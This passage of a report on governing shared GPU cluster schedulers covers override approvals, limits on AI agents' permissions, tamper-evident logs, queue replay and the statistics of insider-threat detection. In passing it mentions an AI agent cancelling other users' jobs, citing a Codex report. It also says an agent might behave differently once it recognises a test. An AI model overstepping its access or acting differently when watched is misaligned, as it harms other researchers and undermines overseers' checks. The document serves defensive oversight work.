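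The two training jobs are delayed by about 20 hours, and their owners know why. Suppose one owner also has a deadline and appeals at 15:00. By 17:00 the manager might move the test to another team's machines, let the override stand, or end it. Ending the override would lose up to two hours of the test, but the test could restart as late as 13:00 on Thursday and still finish in time.

### Emergencies

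Some changes can't wait for a second person's approval. A job may be overwriting somebody's data, or a cooling failure may require an operator to stop half the cluster. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public safety calls for an immediate response. It also describes an "audited override", which people in particular roles may use under conditions the organisation defines in advance.

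When the ordinary procedure would be too slow, an operator could be allowed to stop or hold jobs immediately, and the system would automatically notify the jobs' owners and the approvers. Someone outside the operator's team would review the decision by the next working day. The operator should have to explain the action and why it could not wait for the ordinary procedure.

Promoting a job is rarely urgent, but it can become urgent when the request comes late. If the safety test's owner asked for help at 12:30 on Thursday, even prompt approval would not let the test start until 13:10, which would be too late. The operator could instead start it provisionally at 12:45, with the override ending automatically after an hour unless an approver confirmed it. If the approver refused, the displaced jobs would lose an hour and perhaps 15 minutes of restarting on 64 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. That is a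 tolerable loss from a wrong decision, provided that the same team does not need a provisional start every week.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

A serious objection to the procedure is that approvers will agree to everything. They are busy, the requester is a colleague, and refusing means an argument. Under Ai2's old scheduler, researchers could mark jobs as high priority without giving anything up, and eventually they all did. Approvers could easily end up granting every request too if nobody has to give anything up for an approval.

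Even a weak approval requirement can discourage repeated abuse. Suppose approvers notice only one in five improper requests. An operator then has an 80 per cent chance of getting one such request through, but only an 11 per cent chance of getting all of ten through. Delaying a project for weeks is likely to take many separate changes. But this calculation assumes that approvers judge each request independently, and an operator who learned which approver never reads the requests would do much better.

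Rotating the approvers helps with this, and NIST recommends it as a protection against collusion. The request should also list the jobs it will delay, so that the approver sees its effect on other work as well as the reason for it. A reviewer could occasionally submit a test request that plainly breaks a rule, to check whether anyone refuses it. At 15 minutes each, 12 large overrides a month would take approvers three hours in total, so they should have time to read each request.

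Notifying the owners of delayed jobs is the most valuable part of the procedure because it does not depend on the approver being careful. These owners have a strong reason to read the explanation and object if it is false. A small site that finds the whole procedure too much work could start with notification alone.

None of these measures stops an operator from leaving a rival's job stuck, because doing nothing needs no approval. It helps to limit how long a job can wait and to let any researcher ask someone other than the operator to find out why a job has not started.

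### Limits on AI agents

An agent that runs experiments needs to submit, watch and stop its own jobs. It rarely needs permission to control other users' jobs, and removing that permission is the simplest way to prevent cancellations like those in the Codex report.

Each agent should have its own identity. NIST warns that shared accounts weaken accountability. In Slurm, giving each agent a separate user account without operator or coordinator rights also prevents it from cancelling other agents' jobs.

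In Kubernetes, Kueue's standard user role lets its holder manage the jobs in a namespace, which can include jobs that somebody else submitted. Two agents with this role in the same namespace could delete each other's work, even if they had separate names in the logs. Each agent therefore needs its own namespace, or narrower access controls that the site builds itself.

If each agent has its own identity and the scheduler gives every identity its own share of the cluster, a researcher with ten agents might receive ten shares. The agents' accounts should be under the researcher's, with one budget for all of them. In Slurm, the researcher could be the coordinator of an account that contains only their agents, which would let them stop any of the agents' jobs without gaining control over other people's jobs.

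An agent's permissions can also expire. NIST suggests restricting accounts to particular times or durations, and an agent assigned to one experiment for a week does not need access the following month. If it needs machines somebody else is using, it can file an override request like anyone else, and a person outside the team that would benefit can decide whether to grant it. A second copy of the same agent would be a poor approver because it might well misunderstand the situation in the same way.

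These limits can waste computing time. If an agent notices at 3 a.m. that someone else's job has hung on 64 GPUs, but must wait for the owner to wake at nine, the cluster loses 384 GPU-hours. A site that finds this loss unacceptable can adopt a fixed rule that stops any job after a set period without progress. Owners can read the rule in advance and ask for an exemption for a job that is slow to start, which they can't do if an agent decides for itself which jobs look stuck.

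### Security levels and company frameworks

Published standards for AI security mostly concern insiders who want to steal a model, rather than queue operators. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers a company could probably stop from stealing the weights, from amateurs at level 1, through insiders at level 3, to the most capable states' highest-priority operations at level 5.

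RAND's advice includes reducing the number of people who can access the weights and running a programme to detect insider threats. The programme might catch a malicious queue operator, but restricting access to the weights would not stop one, because the operator already has no access to them. A company could reach a high level on RAND's scale while one operator could still delay any training run.

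In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of weights. Its policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 3.0 of the policy followed in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires security against insider threats, refers to RAND's level 4, and recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

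Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. A requirement to resist insiders could cover a queue operator, but only if the company counts disruption, as well as theft, as a harm. Citing RAND's level 4 does not settle this, because that level measures resistance to theft.

The policy is more relevant to queue operators where it covers AI models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that once Anthropic's models reach a threshold for high-stakes sabotage, the company will describe their capabilities and how it monitors them. That description would naturally include an agent with permission to stop other people's training runs, but not a human with the same permission.

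OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a delayed training run does far less harm than that. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) matches dangerous capabilities with levels of security against the theft of weights. Neither is designed for someone who can disrupt training without stealing anything.

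However, all three companies' frameworks rely on evaluations, which a queue operator can delay. A company could address this by naming the evaluations that must finish before a release and requiring two people to agree before anyone holds, stops or demotes one of those jobs.

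## Finding abuse in scheduling records

An approval procedure helps only with the overrides that go through it. To find the others, a reviewer must work out from the records why each job started when it did, which can be hard. In September 2019, staff at Monash University in Australia could not explain why a one-processor, one-hour job had waited four days. *Scheduling issue* (Tan, 2019), a support request to SchedMD, reported that Slurm ignored attempts to raise the job's priority. SchedMD's engineer asked whether an administrator had set the priority by hand, because Slurm ignores nice values on jobs whose priority was set that way. Tan replied that the staff had not changed it, but the engineer still thought an administrator had, partly because the priority was exactly 18,000.

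Nothing in the request suggests abuse, but it ended without establishing who had set the job's priority or why. The command that breaks a priority into its parts did not list the job, because it omitted jobs with manually set priorities. The log attributed Tan's own attempts to user 0, the root account, which does not identify a person. SchedMD planned to fix the listing, so newer versions may behave differently.

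### What to record

To reconstruct a scheduling decision, a reviewer needs the information below.

| Information | What Slurm keeps | What the site should add |
|---|---|---|
| The job's priority and its parts | One priority number in the job's final record | Regular copies of the parts while the job waits |
| Each override, its author and the reason | A log entry with the account that made the change | A named account for each operator, and a written reason |
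| The policy in force | The current settings | A dated copy of every earlier version |
| Teams' shares and limits | A list of changes, with the time and the person responsible | A copy outside the database |
| The jobs that an override displaced | No complete list | Predicted start times before and after the change |

SchedMD's *sprio* command lists only waiting jobs, so a site has to save the components of each job's priority before the job starts. SchedMD warns that calling the command in a loop from a program can overload the scheduler, but one call covers every waiting job, so a call every ten minutes should be enough. With 2,000 jobs waiting, this would add 288,000 short rows a day, or roughly 30 megabytes.

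Past usage also matters because it affects fair share. An administrator can reset a team's recorded usage to zero, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the accounting database. In the earlier example with jobs A and B, this could raise A's fair-share factor from 0.3 to nearly 1 and put A ahead without an override on either job. A site should check that such a reset appears in the database's list of changes.

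Slurm's logs can leave it unclear whether Slurm preempted a job. In *Inaccurate Preemption Notification?*, a thread on Slurm's mailing list, a user compared two log entries from 2023. One recorded a job as cancelled "due to preemption", while the other recorded only a cancellation, so the user could not tell whether the second job had been preempted. Kueue, by contrast, records in a preempted job's status which workload replaced it and why. A job that stays in the queue while others overtake it gets no such entry, because it has not been preempted.

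### Keeping the records out of operators' hands

An operator who can edit the log can invent a reason for an override after somebody complains. A log that operators cannot change also helps honest ones, because it is much better evidence in their defence. Slurm's administrator comment field is unsuitable as the only record of a reason, because administrators can rewrite it later.

One protection is an append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change or remove old ones. A hash chain makes tampering visible. If $r_n$ is the $n$th entry and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, the log stores

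$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

In a hash-chained log, changing an entry changes its hash and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so another team should regularly receive the latest one. If that team receives it every hour, nobody can rewrite anything more than an hour old without being caught.

A hash reveals changes but cannot restore lost entries, so the site also needs a copy on a system that operators cannot alter. Slurm can send records of finished jobs to an outside server. Those records omit jobs that are still waiting, which an operator may be delaying, so the controller's log should go there too. Slurm can also log the network address and authenticated user for every request to the controller, which helps identify who made a request when several people use one machine.

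Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes records that show who changed what and when. Operators should not be able to edit the policy that determines what Kubernetes records. On Kubernetes or Slurm, an alert should go off if log entries suddenly stop, because an operator may have turned logging off. Old records also need protection, because Slurm permanently deletes records when it purges its database unless the site chooses to archive them.

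### Replaying the queue under the written policy

With these records, a reviewer can simulate what would have happened without an override. The simulation requires each job's submission time, size, time limit and actual running time, and the machines available and policy in force at each moment. The difference between a job's actual and simulated start times shows how much earlier or later it ran.

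Suppose a set of machines runs one job at a time, and four ten-hour jobs are waiting. The policy ranks them A, B, C, D, but an operator moves D to the front.

| Job | Start under the policy | Actual start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 hours | 10 hours | +10 hours |
| B | 10 hours | 20 hours | +10 hours |
| C | 20 hours | 30 hours | +10 hours |
| D | 30 hours | 0 hours | −30 hours |

The average difference is zero, so a reviewer has to look at individual jobs. The replay shows that three owners were displaced, although the operator changed only D's record.

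Real replays are less exact because a small change can alter which jobs fit into gaps, and after a week the simulated queue may look nothing like the real one. It is better to restart the simulation from the actual queue just before each override and simulate the next few days twice, once with the override and once without. Many of the simulator's errors will affect both runs and cancel out. Testing the simulator on a period without overrides shows how large the remaining errors are. If its predictions are usually wrong by two hours, a simulated delay of 20 minutes is weak evidence that the override held up other jobs.

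A replay measures the effect of an override, not whether it was justified. The urgent safety test in the earlier example would show up as a 20-hour delay to two training jobs, even though there was a good reason for it. The replay should use the policy that managers approved, because if an operator has quietly changed the policy's weights, replaying the queue with the new weights would make the result look correct.

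A replay cannot include jobs that people never submitted. It also reveals little about an operator who ignores requests for help. A site can cover part of this gap by logging those requests and how long each went unanswered.

### Comparing similar jobs

Comparing how long different teams' jobs wait in the queue can reveal favouritism that consists of many small changes. But teams run different kinds of work, so their waits may also differ for legitimate reasons.

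| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 80, with an average wait of 2 hours | 20, with an average wait of 2 hours |
| Large jobs | 20, with an average wait of 12 hours | 80, with an average wait of 12 hours |
| All jobs | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Team B's jobs wait two and a half times as long on average because Team B runs more large jobs. The difference disappears when the reviewer compares jobs of the same size.

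The reviewer should also match jobs on hardware, time and entitlement (the team's share and service class). A team that needs the newest GPUs will usually wait longer than one that accepts old ones, and everybody waits longer before a conference deadline. The reviewer should compare preemptions per 1,000 hours of running time, because a job that runs for a week has more chances to lose its machines than one that runs for an hour.

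Matching can also hide abuse. If an operator moves a team's jobs to a lower service class, the jobs will wait about as long as others in that class, so a reviewer who matches on the final class will find nothing wrong. The comparison should use the class and share that each job was entitled to when its owner submitted it.

Slurm's measure of waiting time can mislead a reviewer in two ways. It starts counting when a job becomes eligible to run, so it leaves out any earlier delay. If an operator postpones a job's earliest start by two days and the job starts an hour after that, the record shows a wait of one hour, although the owner has waited 49. SchedMD also notes that returning a job to the queue resets its submission time, so the reviewer has to ask for the records of the job's earlier runs to find the original time.

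Some differences will arise by chance. If a site compares 50 teams every month and flags any result that would occur by chance 1 per cent of the time, it can expect about six false alarms a year.

### Looking for repeated favouritism

A pattern of overrides might reveal a motive, which a single override rarely does. The reviewer can total the delays found in the replays for each pair of operator and team, then look for operators who repeatedly help or harm the same team.

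Suppose ten teams of similar size share a cluster, and each override mainly delays one team. An operator who makes 40 overrides a year would delay each team about four times on average. The probability of delaying a given team 12 or more times by chance is about 1 in 2,600. But with 20 such operators there are 200 operator-team pairs to check, and the probability that at least one pair reaches 12 by chance is about 7 per cent.

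There may also be an ordinary explanation. The operator may look after the machines that the team uses, or work the shift when its jobs usually fail. Comparing operators who do the same work on the same shift removes some of these explanations. Comparing an operator with their own past is less reliable, because someone who has always favoured their friends will show no change.

Reviewers can test an AI agent more directly by showing it a copy of the same queue with the team names swapped and seeing whether its decisions change. Repeating this many times would distinguish a preference for a team from random variation, though an agent that recognised the test might behave differently in real work.

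### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a large organisation makes 10,000 overrides a year, of which five are abusive. A detector catches 90 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will produce about 4.5 correct alerts and 100 false ones. The probability that an alert is correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 9{,}995} \approx 0.043$$

Only four or five of the roughly 104 alerts a year point to real abuse. Investigating them all at two hours each would take about 208 hours, which may be manageable. Treating every alert as proof of misconduct would do serious harm, because about 100 of them are false.

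Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cases of abuse. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate overrides, about 31 per cent of its alerts would be real. Requiring a second, independent check with the original error rates to agree would do better still, flagging about four abusive overrides and one legitimate one. In practice the two checks would not be independent, because an unusual but legitimate emergency could easily trigger both.

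### What research on insider detection has achieved

Most published detectors are designed to catch people who steal data or sabotage office computers. Researchers often test them on the CERT dataset, which consists of simulated office activity logs from Carnegie Mellon University. One version covers 1,000 employees over 17 months and includes logins, web browsing, file access and removable drive use. It simulates three kinds of insider: an employee who uploads data to WikiLeaks, one who steals data before joining a competitor, and a system administrator who records a supervisor's keystrokes.

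In *Predicting Malicious Insider Threat Scenarios Using Organizational Data and a Heterogeneous Stack-Classifier*, Hall, Pitropakis and colleagues trained a detector to find the employees who uploaded data. One month of records contained 7,260 daily summaries, of which 18 were threats. They kept all 18 but only 270 of the others. The detector caught 14 of the 18 threats and wrongly flagged 8 of the 270 other summaries. It therefore classified 95.8 per cent of the 288 summaries correctly, compared with 93.8 per cent for a program that never flagged anyone.

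At the same error rate, the full month would have produced about 215 false alarms alongside the 14 correct ones. The detector's inputs also included whether each employee would still work there the following month. All the simulated thieves left, but a real investigator could not have known at the time who would leave.

Many later studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of threats that the detector catches):

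$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score depends heavily on the proportion of threats in the test. The table uses the detector from the override example, which has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Share of cases that are abusive | Alerts that are correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 |
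| 0.05%, as in the override example | 4% | 0.08 |

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used artificial system logs in which 1 per cent of entries were threats. That rate is closer to reality than a balanced test's, but still 20 times the rate in the override example.

Newer simulations suggest that CERT is too easy. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, with 15 kinds of insider attack. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT, where behaviour follows simple, repetitive rules. All the detectors also did worse on data that differed from their training data. Even this harder test may be too easy, because it contained one attack entry for every four normal ones.

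*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten language models on a simulated company. All ten identified both main insiders, but they differed widely in false alarms. Before any insider had begun to misbehave, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while one model flagged 39. That model's final F1 score was 0.80, the same as seven of the others, so the score alone would not have revealed its false alarms.

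Eight of the ten models, all but Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also treated a victim as a suspect. An insider had tricked a colleague over the phone and then used the colleague's account. The eight models detected the strange login and the phone call but still suspected the colleague. The same mistake could happen on a cluster where someone borrows an operator's account, or where an agent works under one. Flynt used a single simulated company, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the general warning that models can mistake a victim for a suspect.

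None of these studies tests a detector on abuse of a job scheduler. Their datasets consist of records such as logins, emails, files and network traffic. The 90 per cent and 1 per cent in the override example are therefore assumptions. A site could estimate its own rates by adding invented abusive overrides to a copy of its old records and counting how many its checks find, but the estimate would be reliable only to the extent that the invented overrides resemble real abuse.

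Le's 2021 thesis, *A Machine Learning Based Framework for User-Centered Insider Threat Detection*, reports results for different investigation budgets, which limit how much analysts can examine. This approach makes sense for overrides too. A reviewer with time for 20 cases a year could start with those that caused the most unexplained delay.

### The cost to staff

If 20 operators share the 10,000 overrides equally, each makes 500. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest operator will receive five alerts a year on average and has a more than 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one. Counting alerts against people would therefore punish nearly everyone, especially those who take the most difficult shifts.

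Fear of an investigation could also do more harm than the abuse. An operator may refuse an urgent request because doing nothing looks safer than making another override. If this stopped one in 20 legitimate overrides, about 500 jobs a year would not get the override they needed, compared with five abusive overrides.

Detectors can score workers on their personal details as well as their behaviour. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained language models on ordinary days in the CERT data and used them to score how unusual other days looked. The data included each worker's position and simulated personality. A day with misuse scored higher than a normal day for the same person 68 per cent of the time when the score covered all the data, and 85 per cent of the time when it covered only behaviour. Guessing would give 50 per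 cent. Even when only behaviour was scored, the model's input still included the personal details, and swapping in another worker's profile changed the score for identical behaviour.

The explanations for such scores may be unreliable too. Angdembay removed particular patterns inside the models and compared the results with a control to test whether those patterns affected the score. In 33 of 34 runs, a modest change in the method for choosing the control removed at least 58 per cent of the measured effect or reversed it. A manager should not treat such an explanation as evidence of what an operator intended.

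Reviewers of a queue have little need to monitor private messages or personality, because the scheduling records, the reason for the override and the displaced jobs contain most of what they need. A reviewer can first judge the decision without seeing the operator's name, then ask the operator for an explanation before involving a manager. Angdembay cites CERT guidance that also separates noticing an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and that stresses confidentiality.

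### Letting users check the queue

Open queue records let people who understand the jobs share the work of checking for abuse. A researcher whose job was delayed by two days knows whether the delay mattered, and may know that the supposedly urgent job that displaced it was not urgent. They can also report the problem within hours, while a statistical check may need months of overrides to find a pattern. Operators may find open records less intrusive than secret monitoring, because they can see the same records as everyone else.

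Users will also make false accusations. A researcher whose large job waits ten hours may blame the operator after seeing a colleague's small job start in two. Publishing wait times for comparable jobs would answer many of these complaints. Users also cannot judge scheduling decisions made for reasons the organisation keeps secret, such as an unannounced release.

Open records also reveal research plans. A university with outside users or commercial partners may therefore have to hide each user's jobs from the others, as HPC Wiki recommends. Within a single company, colleagues often know much about each other's plans already, so the case for open records is stronger.

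A site can show everyone each job's size, service class, wait and any override, but withhold its name, script and owner. Removing names offers limited protection, since a job on 1,024 GPUs may be recognisable from its size alone. For such jobs, the site could publish the details a few months later and have a reviewer with access to the project check the overrides in the meantime.
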